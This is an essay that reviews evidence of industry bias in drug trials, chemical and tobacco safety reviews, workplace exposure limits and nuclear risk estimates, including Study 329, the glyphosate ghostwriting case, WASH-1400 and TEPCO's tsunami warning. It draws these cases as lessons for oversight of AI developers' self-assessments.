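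Journals may still be presenting negative trials as positive. In November 2026 the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy published a letter in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* about the main trial of Auvelity, a recent antidepressant. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, Kennedy says that the journal had presented the trial as clearly positive, although the FDA had judged it negative.

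Turner's studies cover only trials that companies submitted for approval. They show that companies' results reached journals selectively, but not that academics, who also like to publish successes, behave any better. Journals may also have rejected some of the unpublished trials, though the companies still decided how to present the published ones.

### How Study 329 misreported harms

A 2001 article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* reported the results of Study 329 and called paroxetine safe and effective for adolescents. In 2015, Le Noury and colleagues went back to the company's original plan and data on the 275 patients and concluded that the drug was neither safe nor effective for them.

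The plan had two main measures of success and six secondary ones. On the main depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The plan had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on any of the planned measures. The 2001 article reported significant benefits on four measures that were not in the plan. According to the company's own report on the trial, these measures came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for that document but never received it.

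Their efficacy figures agreed with those in the company's report. The article could highlight the favourable numbers, so nobody needed to falsify any.

The coding and reporting of side effects also obscured harms. Doctors in the trial described side effects in their own words, and company staff translated these notes into standard terms. Under the company's system, suicidal thoughts and acts could be coded as "emotional lability," which sounds like moodiness. The 2001 article then listed only side effects that affected more than 5% of patients, so it could omit a problem that affected four of the 93 patients on paroxetine. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the notes without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and found a clinically significant increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine.

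They also checked the original records of 93 patients and found adverse events that the company had not listed. The paroxetine group had 23 of these, 12 of them psychiatric, compared with 10 in the placebo group. The work was slow because the full trial's records ran to about 77,000 pages and the company allowed access only through a remote computer system. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the records they checked.

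Coding a side effect takes judgement, as did classifying the growths in rat livers. Le Noury and colleagues give the example of a sore throat, which could be an ordinary inflammation or a muscle reaction to the drug. But a reader of the 2001 article is unlikely to have learned from the term "emotional lability" that teenagers had become suicidal.

The critics also had conflicts of interest. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that one had been an expert witness for people suing over paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents about Study 329. If conflicts of interest count against SmithKline Beecham's researchers, they count here too. But the reanalysts used the company's own plan, had GlaxoSmithKline (the company's successor) approve their method before they began, and made their data available for others to check. GlaxoSmithKline maintained that the 2001 article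 "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors," which may be true even if the article is inaccurate.

Correction of the 2001 article has been slow. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, some of which concerned the article and the promotion of paroxetine for adolescents. The journal first attached a warning to the article in September 2025, after a lawyer sued to force its retraction. By then other papers had cited it 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, and the journal had not finished its own review, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

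### Do companies simply test better drugs?

Individual scandals cannot explain an average across thousands of trials, but the way companies choose which drugs to test could. A late-stage trial costs about $35 million, so a company has a strong incentive to drop weak drugs early and fund those most likely to succeed. Its trials would then succeed more often even if everyone involved acted properly. The pooled comparisons cannot rule this out because the sponsored and independent studies did not necessarily test the same drugs.

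Oostrom avoided the problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three that had other funding. In trials of paroxetine against placebo, the response rate was 16 percentage points higher for the drug when its manufacturer was involved (47% against 31%) and 2 points higher when it wasn't (25% against 23%).

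Oostrom made such comparisons across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's measured advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its manufacturer was involved, about half the average advantage of 0.35. The manufacturer's involvement also raised a drug's chance of coming first in its trial by 28 percentage points. Companies tended to fund more effective drugs, but this cannot explain a difference between trials of the same drug. The effect fell by 15% when Oostrom looked only at trials from after a drug's approval, so the age of the drugs does not explain much of it either.

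Unpublished trials seem to explain most of what is left of the sponsorship effect. Oostrom had data on 77 of them, and including these cut the effect by a fifth. But of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the sample, which suggests that about four trials took place for every one with known results. If the missing trials resembled the 77 unpublished ones, including them all would remove about 90% of the effect, though this estimate is rough and has a wide margin of error. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading journals began to require registration.

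Differences in dose, trial length and the kinds of patients enrolled explained only about 4% of the effect, though the margin of error runs from below zero to 45%. Sponsors may also have designed their trials favourably in ways not recorded in the data, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

Outright tampering seems to matter less. If researchers often adjusted failed results to reach statistical significance, an unusual number of results would fall just past the threshold. *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, by Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, found no such cluster among the drug trials reported to the main American registry.

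For antidepressants, then, sponsors' choice of more promising drugs explains only part of the effect, and the rest looks like bias. The evidence for bias is weaker elsewhere. For antipsychotics alone, Oostrom could not distinguish the effect from zero, and nobody knows how much of the gap in the wider medical literature would remain if trials compared identical drugs.

### Newer studies

Most research since 2020 has found the same pattern. One exception is *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (2023), which found no link between industry funding and the size of treatment effects in cardiovascular trials. The ratio of effects between industry-funded and other trials was 1.01, where 1 would mean no difference. But industry had funded 88% of the trials, so the study had few others to compare them with and may have missed a real effect.

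The biologics study is also less clear than its headline figures suggest. Sponsored trials succeeded more often both when the comparator was an active drug (85% against 71%) and when it was placebo or nothing (89% against 80%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The choice of comparator may have produced part of the overall gap, or the groups may have been too small for the differences to reach significance, since only 37 trials had no industry funding.

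*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared levels of company involvement in 409 highly cited trials that had at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with a company employee among the authors also produced favourable results more often. Companies may take sole charge of the drugs they have most faith in, which could explain some of these differences.

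*Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (2024) examined 82 sponsored trials of antibody drugs. Where the funder owned the data and the right to publish, 81% of trials reached a conclusion in the drug's favour, compared with 63% where it did not. The gap between fully and partly funded trials was smaller, at 79% against 69%. If unpublished trials cause most of the bias, one would expect control over publication to matter more than the amount of funding, but the sample is too small to settle whether it does.

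## What do chemicals and tobacco show about industry-made safety judgements?

Research on chemicals and tobacco is closer to what AI developers study than most drug trials are, because it tests whether a product does harm rather than whether a treatment works. Chemical and food companies have also helped decide how much exposure counts as safe. A company can bias a safety judgement by producing misleading data, by interpreting data in its own favour or by getting the safe level set too high. The remedy depends on which of these has happened, since a better experiment will not correct a limit that is too high.

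### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastics and the resins that line food cans. Most people swallow small amounts in their food. BPA weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen, and scientists have argued for decades about whether such small amounts do harm.

Toxicologists usually derive a safe dose from the highest dose that does not harm animals, which assumes that any harm from a small dose would also appear at larger ones. Hormones can violate that assumption. *The Toxic Origins of Disease* explains that they normally stimulate their receptors at low concentrations but can block the same pathway at high ones. If BPA behaves like this, the usual tests could miss its effects, and regulators might have to reassess many other chemicals at great cost to the companies that make them.

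In a 2005 commentary, the biologists Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes sorted animal studies of low-dose bisphenol A by funder. Most of the government-funded studies reported effects, and none of the industry-funded ones did. They were responding to a Harvard Center for Risk Analysis report, paid for by the American Plastics Council, that called the evidence for low-dose effects "very weak." Vom Saal and Hughes (2006) wrote in *Bisphenol A* that the Harvard report covered only 19 of a much larger number of available studies, and that a full review led to the opposite conclusion.

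Results differ by funder much more sharply than in drug trials, but the studies also differed in method. Vom Saal and Hughes complained that some of the negative studies used a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen. Such rats could look healthy even if BPA harms more sensitive animals. Researchers can check for this by giving some of the rats a known oestrogen. If those rats don't respond either, a negative result for BPA is little evidence that it is safe.

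Regulators trusted the industry's studies because they followed official test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on how laboratories run studies and keep records. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers and colleagues, 2009) objected that the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had relied mainly on a few such studies. A panel of 38 experts and several reviews, together covering about 700 articles, had raised much greater concern. Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, defended the guideline studies, some of which she had directed. She argued that they serve a different purpose from exploratory research, and described how scientists validate a new measurement before it enters the guidelines. Validation does protect regulators from false alarms, but good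 records only show that a laboratory carried out its plan, which may have been unable to detect the harm.

American agencies tried to settle the dispute with a joint programme called CLARITY-BPA. According to EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023), government scientists ran a two-year guideline study in rats. University researchers then looked for other effects in animals raised under the same conditions and given the same doses, without knowing which dose each animal had received. Some rats received a synthetic oestrogen to check their sensitivity. The two sides shared the same programme, so neither could attribute the other's results to its rats, doses or funders.

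They still disagreed about the results. According to *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors*, low doses of BPA had no consistent effects in the guideline study on the measures most sensitive to oestrogen, while the synthetic oestrogen clearly affected them. So the rats were sensitive enough, at least to that drug. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* instead emphasises that the lowest dose of BPA affected the brain, prostate, ovary, mammary gland and heart, and that both the guideline study and the university studies found such effects.

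Regulators also disagree more than they used to. EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake 20,000-fold in 2023, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* reports that agencies in North America, Australia and Asia see no significant risk in current intakes, which they put below 500 nanograms per kilogram. Someone near the top of that range would take in about 2,500 times what EFSA considers tolerable.

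Funding cannot explain the whole dispute, because the publicly funded scientists in CLARITY-BPA shared animals and still disagreed about which changes in a rat count as harm. The Harvard report looks like biased interpretation because it left out most of the evidence. The choice of rats and measurements may also have biased the data from the industry's experiments, but sorting studies by funder cannot prove that it did.

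### Reviews of passive smoking

Interpretation is easier to isolate in review articles, because their authors draw on a shared body of published studies. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. The odds of concluding that passive smoking is harmless were 88 times higher for reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry than for other reviews. The industry also paid for research through bodies it presented as independent.

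The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of the independent reviews had called passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91% of the industry-linked ones did, or about nine times the share. The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* misread the ratio, as is common, and reported that authors with industry ties were 88 times more likely to reach that conclusion. Even a ninefold difference is enormous. In drug trials, sponsored papers were only about a third more likely than others to reach a favourable conclusion.

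Barnes and Bero tested whether low-quality reviews were more likely to conclude that secondhand smoke is harmless. After controlling for each article's quality, topic and year, they found that only a tie to the tobacco industry predicted its conclusion. Very few of the reviews were systematic, so most authors could choose which studies to include and how much weight to give them. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

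This is a clear case of biased interpretation, though the companies may not have changed anybody's mind. They could have found the few scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write. Tobacco is also an extreme example, and an odds ratio of 88 is unlikely elsewhere. But the reviewers' freedom to select and weigh evidence is common. Researchers who run a drug trial have to report a measured result, even if they describe it favourably in the conclusion. An analyst who decides whether an AI model's benefits justify its risks has more of the reviewers' freedom, because the decision requires selecting and weighing very different kinds of evidence.

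### Workplace exposure limits

Chemical companies have also helped set the safe level itself. A threshold limit value, or TLV, is the concentration of a substance in workplace air that nearly all workers should be able to breathe day after day without harm. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private association despite its name, publishes these limits, and many countries adopted them. After Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, almost all of the association's 1968 list became law in the United States.

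From the beginning, the association's committee weighed workers' health against the cost to industry. Each TLV therefore contained a judgement about acceptable risk, although it looked like a scientific measurement.

In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) reviewed the committee's published reasons for its limits on just under 600 substances. For 104 of them, the committee had relied heavily on unpublished information from companies, and for 15 of those it had no other information. Castleman and Ziem had to judge for themselves what counted as heavy reliance, and they expected other experts to draw up a slightly different list.

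The researchers tried to obtain the unpublished material and found written copies of far less than half. The committee had received some of it only by telephone. One limit rested on "observations" in the rubber industry that workers had breathed zinc stearate dust for many years without ill effects. B.F. Goodrich, the source, had thrown away the correspondence and told the researchers that nobody had made an organised study of those workers. For an iron compound, the committee cited a DuPont experiment in which none of six rats died. DuPont's report also recorded that the testicles of all six had wasted away, but the committee's account left this out. It is unclear whether DuPont ever told the committee.

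Company employees also worked with the committee. Toxicologists from Dow Chemical began in 1970, and an industrial hygienist from DuPont joined them in 1972. The committee gave them the main responsibility for reviewing their own employers' major products. Dow's Theodore Torkelson, for example, reviewed vinyl chloride and Dow's insecticide Dursban. He and the DuPont hygienist held two of the four seats on the subcommittee for substances that cause cancer.

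Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and longtime committee member, complained about this when he retired in 1975. The committee had set the limit for ethylene glycol, an antifreeze ingredient, at 100 parts per million, a concentration that volunteers sitting still had found intolerable within minutes or even seconds. Elkins believed that an industry representative had recommended the figure, and said such representatives often proposed limits "much above the action levels used in their own plants." This gap is some of the best evidence here of a biased threshold, because it suggests that companies could meet stricter limits than those they recommended for everybody. It does not prove bad faith, since a careful employer may want to stay well below any official limit.

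With arsenic, the data and their interpretation were also at fault. In 1948, British researchers published strong evidence of lung and skin cancer among workers who made arsenic-based sheep dip. That year the committee raised its limit from 100 to 500 micrograms per cubic metre of air without explaining why. It later defended the higher figure with a confidential report from the medical director of the American Smelting and Refining Company. The committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, wrote back that he was surprised by such a "clean bill of health" when so much pointed to a link between arsenic and lung cancer.

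The medical director published his results in 1963. He had compared smelter workers who were exposed to arsenic with colleagues who supposedly were not, but both groups had more lung cancer than other men in Washington state. He later conceded that the second group had also been exposed, at lower levels. A government institute re-examined his figures and, contrary to his conclusions, found an increase in lung cancer deaths. In 1978, federal regulators set the legal limit for arsenic at 10 micrograms, a fiftieth of the old limit.

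The committee had few other sources of information. Government toxicologists had little access to factories, professors depended on industry for research money and for their students' jobs, and no law required companies to share what they knew. In 1969, Stokinger called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic", but he also thought companies alone were responsible for testing their products. A regulator that relies on AI developers to test their own models could likewise need the companies' data to set a limit but be unable to check it.

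The association responded to the criticism by removing the references to unpublished company communications from the next edition of its documentation, as Castleman (1994) reported in *ACGIH*. It did not publish the missing evidence, and readers of that edition could no longer see which limits had depended on those communications.

### Food additives that companies declare safe

American food companies can decide for themselves that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe." *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined 451 such decisions. Employees of the manufacturer made 22% of them, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). Consultants hired by the manufacturer, or panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultants, made the other 78%. Companies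 did not have to report any of these decisions to the FDA, and outsiders cannot examine a decision that a company does not disclose.

The study also highlighted an emeritus professor of toxicology who had served on many of the panels. A critic quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* replied that Neltner and colleagues "should be pleased" to see someone of such calibre involved. Judging a food ingredient does take expertise, and experience is no fault, but the company chooses the experts. Neltner told Reuters that this creates "a lot of possibilities for undue influence," as Seaman (2013) reported in *Industry Influence Found in Food Additive Reports*. Even if every expert on the panel is sincere, a manufacturer can keep inviting those who tend to approve ingredients and stop inviting those who don't.

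Neltner and colleagues counted conflicts of interest but did not test the ingredients, so their study does not show that any decision was wrong. It describes an arrangement in which the manufacturer controls how the evidence is interpreted and where the threshold for safety is set, and in which a bias in either would be very hard to detect. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) found that the conflicts persisted ten years later, when manufacturers were still responsible for determining that their own ingredients were safe.

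### The ghostwritten glyphosate review

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller, and Monsanto sold it under the name Roundup. In 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of its safety by three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup does not pose a health risk to people.

In 2017, a lawsuit by people with cancer made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto do the writing, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak." The employee recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review this way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

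By then the review was among the most cited 0.1% of academic works on glyphosate. Alexander Kaurov, who studies scientific discourse, and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes traced its use in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The Canadian Forest Service cited it in 2011 when addressing whether glyphosate causes cancer, and described such reviews as "the most credible and reliable sources of information." Public health agencies in the United States and New Zealand kept citing it without any warning after 2017. New Zealand's health service used it as late as 2024, in guidelines for officials who investigate drifting farm chemicals, according to Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*.

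In July 2025, Kaurov and Oreskes became the first to ask the journal's current editor, Martin van den Berg, to retract the review, and he did so that November. His main reason was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write it without being named as authors. He also objected that its conclusion about cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies although other studies existed. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that Monsanto's part "did not rise to the level of authorship" (Undark, 2026). The review did acknowledge support from Monsanto scientists, and in 2017 Williams's medical college found no evidence that he had broken its rules on ghostwriting.

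A group of 66 researchers has called for the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, point out that the retraction notice identified no scientific error in the review. The missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not provide them, and the review had disclosed that they were missing. Regulators who later saw all the studies reached similar conclusions. EFSA said in 2017 that its own risk assessment would not have changed even if the review had been ghostwritten.

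These are good reasons why the retraction should not change anyone's estimate of the cancer risk very much, but they are a much weaker defence of the review. Officials cited it because three outside experts seemed to have examined the evidence and found the product safe. If Monsanto wrote it, those officials were reading the manufacturer's opinion of its own product. So the case shows a company controlling an interpretation and presenting it as independent, whether or not the interpretation was correct.

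Some of the editorial's evidence has the same weakness. Borgert and colleagues cite a 2015 review led by the toxicologist Helmut Greim, who is also one of the 66. The same Monsanto email had proposed Greim as a signatory for the new paper. His review listed a Monsanto employee as an author. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reported that the review's publisher is investigating it and a 2013 paper. Authors on both papers stand by them, and Bayer calls the allegations "absurd." The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited both papers in a 2018 document on glyphosate.

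The critics have interests too. Jason MacLean, one of the researchers pressing for the new retractions, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. Borgert and colleagues also object that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to campaigns against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research. Ten of the editorial's 66 signatories declared interests of their own, including work for organisations with a stake in glyphosate.

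### Why agencies still disagree about glyphosate

The ghostwritten review explains little of why public agencies now disagree about glyphosate. In 2015, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans," while the EPA says it is not likely to cause cancer. They differ partly because IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators assess whether it will do so at the doses people actually encounter. IARC also uses published research, whereas regulators give much weight to studies that manufacturers commission. Companies in the EU must now report these studies to the authorities in advance.

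But agencies can also disagree about much the same evidence. In November 2026, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released three analyses of existing research. They found strong evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals, and an association with blood cancers in people, though the human studies were not consistent. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) attributes the contrast with the EPA mainly to the agencies' rules for assessing evidence. The centre, which campaigns against pesticides, accuses the EPA of repeatedly departing from its own cancer guidelines. A federal appeals court rejected the EPA's cancer finding in 2022, partly for that reason.

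The blog post *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) argues that the NIH analyses contain no new data and that the existing data show little sign of a link between glyphosate and cancer. It also points out that the NIH belongs to the health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has directed large sums to glyphosate research after years of calling the chemical dangerous. In 2017, Kennedy was one of the lawyers for people suing Monsanto over glyphosate. Public funding removes the manufacturer's interest in the result, but the politician in charge of the funding can have an interest too.

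The EPA will have to judge this evidence soon. Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026) quotes an EPA spokesman as saying the agency will evaluate the NIH work "the same way we evaluate every study." Neeley's *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (2026) reports that the agency expects to finish an updated risk assessment early in 2027. Its judgement will matter more than before because the Supreme Court made it much harder in June 2026 for people with cancer to sue pesticide manufacturers.

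## What do nuclear power and fossil fuels show about industry risk estimates?

Lawsuits, archives and accident inquiries have revealed some private risk estimates from energy companies and the agencies that promoted those companies, so researchers can compare what these organisations knew with what they told the public. In the best-documented cases, the specialists did fairly good work, and the most serious problems began when other people summarised, shelved or contradicted it.

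### How the Reactor Safety Study came about

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a government body, commissioned the first full calculation of the risk from nuclear power. The AEC was responsible for promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it, so it had its own interest in the result.

The AEC was also embarrassed by an earlier report. In 1957, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. They thought such an accident extremely unlikely but had no way to calculate its probability. When the AEC had the report updated in 1965, the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger. The AEC did not publish the update.

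According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the AEC's general manager thought a new study would "bury" the 1957 report. James Ramey, an influential commissioner, resisted any study of consequences until someone had shown convincingly that accidents were improbable. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. He relented in May 1973, after the study's director gave a rough estimate of one in a million for the probability of an accident with serious health effects. The team had done little of the detailed analysis by then, and Wellock calls the figure "more judgment than method." So the AEC approved the full study when it expected a reassuring result.

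Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. The AEC had recruited him because its own credibility was low. He worked part-time, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran the project from day to day. About 60 people worked on it over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. Only about ten were AEC employees, but most of the work took place at the agency's headquarters. Congress meanwhile abolished the AEC because its two duties conflicted. Its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final report, known to specialists as WASH-1400, in October 1975.

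### Chaining the failures together

No large commercial reactor in the US had melted down, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate the probability of a meltdown from smaller failures. They combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the breakdown of one of those systems and traces it back to the faulty pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. The team had data on how often such parts fail, so they could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if nobody had seen it happen.

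Suppose that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and that either of two emergency pumps can then cool the reactor. Each pump fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, and the core will melt once in 10 million years. But if a mechanic's mistake also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, both will fail about 11 times in 10,000, which makes a meltdown 11 times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooks it can greatly underestimate the risk even if every other number is right.

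The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, or once in 200 years across the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980. They thought most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building and the weather would usually limit people's exposure to radiation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) compared its results with everyday dangers in its executive summary. It estimated an American's yearly chance of dying at 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million from lightning. For someone living near a reactor, the chance of dying in a reactor accident was estimated at 1 in 5 billion. The study also estimated that the 100 reactors together were as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor.

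These comparisons had two weaknesses. The road deaths came from official statistics, while the reactor deaths came from a long calculation that nobody could check against experience. The main charts also counted only people who would die soon after an accident, because the team had no matching figures on the long-term effects of other disasters. Elsewhere in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year could cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. The charts included none of these cancers, which would total about 5,000 over 30 years at that rate.

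The team wrote that they had not judged whether the risk was acceptable, and that "a broader segment of society" should decide. But the comparisons encouraged readers to accept reactors because they seemed safer than cars, a method that Fischhoff and colleagues called bootstrapping. The NRC also encouraged this in its press release, which praised the study as "soundly based and impressive" and said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to cause fatal accidents.

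According to Wellock, Ramey added the section of comparisons that became the executive summary, partly for its value in public relations. But the technical team still produced a result that its biased sponsor, the AEC, had not wanted. In its 1974 draft, the team estimated the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 17,000 a year, almost 60 times the one in a million that many regulators had assumed.

### What the Lewis committee found

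Morris Udall, the chairman of a congressional committee, complained to the NRC in 1977 that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC asked seven experts to review the study under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included earlier critics and defenders of the study, and one member worked for the electricity industry's research institute.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called Rasmussen's study honest and conscientious and its method sound. They could not tell whether its estimate of the chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were much too narrow. Rasmussen's team had estimated that their probabilities could be off by about a factor of five in either direction. Lewis and colleagues blamed thin data, poor statistics and the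 treatment of common-cause failures. They were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human error added as little risk as Rasmussen's team claimed. Some other errors overstated the risk. For example, the team had not accounted for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency.

Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to believe Rasmussen's had understated the risk, but was sure it had understated the uncertainty. The difference matters to anyone setting a limit. If a regulator will accept one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, an estimate of one in 20,000 shows that the limit is met when the margin of error is small, but not when the true figure could easily be one in 2,000.

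Lewis and colleagues also found that the report was too hard to follow for outsiders to check it properly, and that some sound criticisms of the draft had received evasive answers or none. They were harshest about the executive summary, by far the most widely read part. It did not convey the full consequences of an accident or how uncertain the probabilities were, and they thought nobody should present it as a summary of the report. Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary had been "written as a public statement that reactors were safe."

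The NRC accepted the findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. From then on, the staff could send out the study only with a copy of the Lewis review. But the commission supported wider use of the study's method where the data were good enough.

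The electricity industry's researchers disputed part of this in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*. They argued that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic and could be too optimistic by at most a factor of four. The industry had an obvious interest in saying so, though its earlier reviews of the study had agreed with Lewis and colleagues on most other points.

Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A small leak through a stuck valve caused the accident, and confused operators made it worse. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving these risks too little attention. The NRC had publicised the study's reassuring findings instead of this useful warning.

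The accident is also weak evidence about the estimate. The largest commercial reactors had run for roughly 300 reactor-years by 1978. At one meltdown every 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one meltdown in 300 reactor-years is about 1.5%. Three Mile Island could still have been bad luck, and a single accident is not enough to establish the true rate. Bartel (2016) reports in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the NRC, that the physicist Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis committee, later said the study's frequencies were "more or less right." After the accident, the commission extended its use of resident inspectors to every plant, and some people now propose these inspectors as a model for overseeing AI developers.

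### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

Engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, produced an alarming estimate of the tsunami risk, and their managers put it aside. The plant stood on ground 10 metres above sea level and, according to TEPCO, its design allowed for a tsunami of 5.4 to 6.1 metres. In 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima, where the plant's design assumed that none would occur.

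Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of a review published ten years after the accident, uses court records to reconstruct what followed. In the spring of 2008, a TEPCO contractor calculated from the government's warning that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres. The company's civil engineers began to study seawalls and breakwaters. On July 31, Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the warning. TEPCO would keep its old design height until the society reported.

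Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, testified that he "lost heart" at the meeting. His manager saw the decision as "buying time." Another engineer expected the society to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, because he knew of no technical grounds for rejecting the government's view. A senior manager had thought it unrealistic to protect the plant against a 15.7-metre wave, but later admitted to prosecutors that the company had no particular scientific basis for overruling its engineers.

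Muto's 2008 decision had left the height of the water unsettled, and this became a reason for more delay. In 2009, the civil engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan protective measures. A colleague responsible for equipment asked how he could expect busy manufacturers to work on the problem when nobody had settled the height.

TEPCO also tried to influence what the government said about the danger. On March 3, 2011, it asked officials to reword a draft assessment of past giant tsunamis, partly because readers might conclude that such tsunamis had struck repeatedly. A new draft on March 8 said the data were insufficient to tell whether they had. The day before, TEPCO had shown the nuclear regulator its high tsunami estimates. On March 11, a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out almost all its power, and three reactors lost their cooling.

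In its own 2012 report, TEPCO concluded that its employees had "never imagined" such an earthquake and tsunami. Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* reported that the company had earlier defended its inaction by calling the 2008 calculation a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of the wave's source. This defence has some merit, because the calculation was based on an earthquake from another part of the coast, and asking a learned society to check a surprising number is not unreasonable. A Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence in 2019, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld Muto's acquittal in 2025.

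But the engineers' estimate was worth acting on even if it was uncertain. In Rudner's terms, TEPCO demanded strong evidence to accept the higher wave estimate but very little to keep relying on the lower one. While it waited, it could also have made cheap preparations that would have helped whatever the exact height of the wave. A government investigation committee found in *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*, part of its interim report, that the plant had no stock of batteries, power-supply vehicles or manual for a total loss of power.

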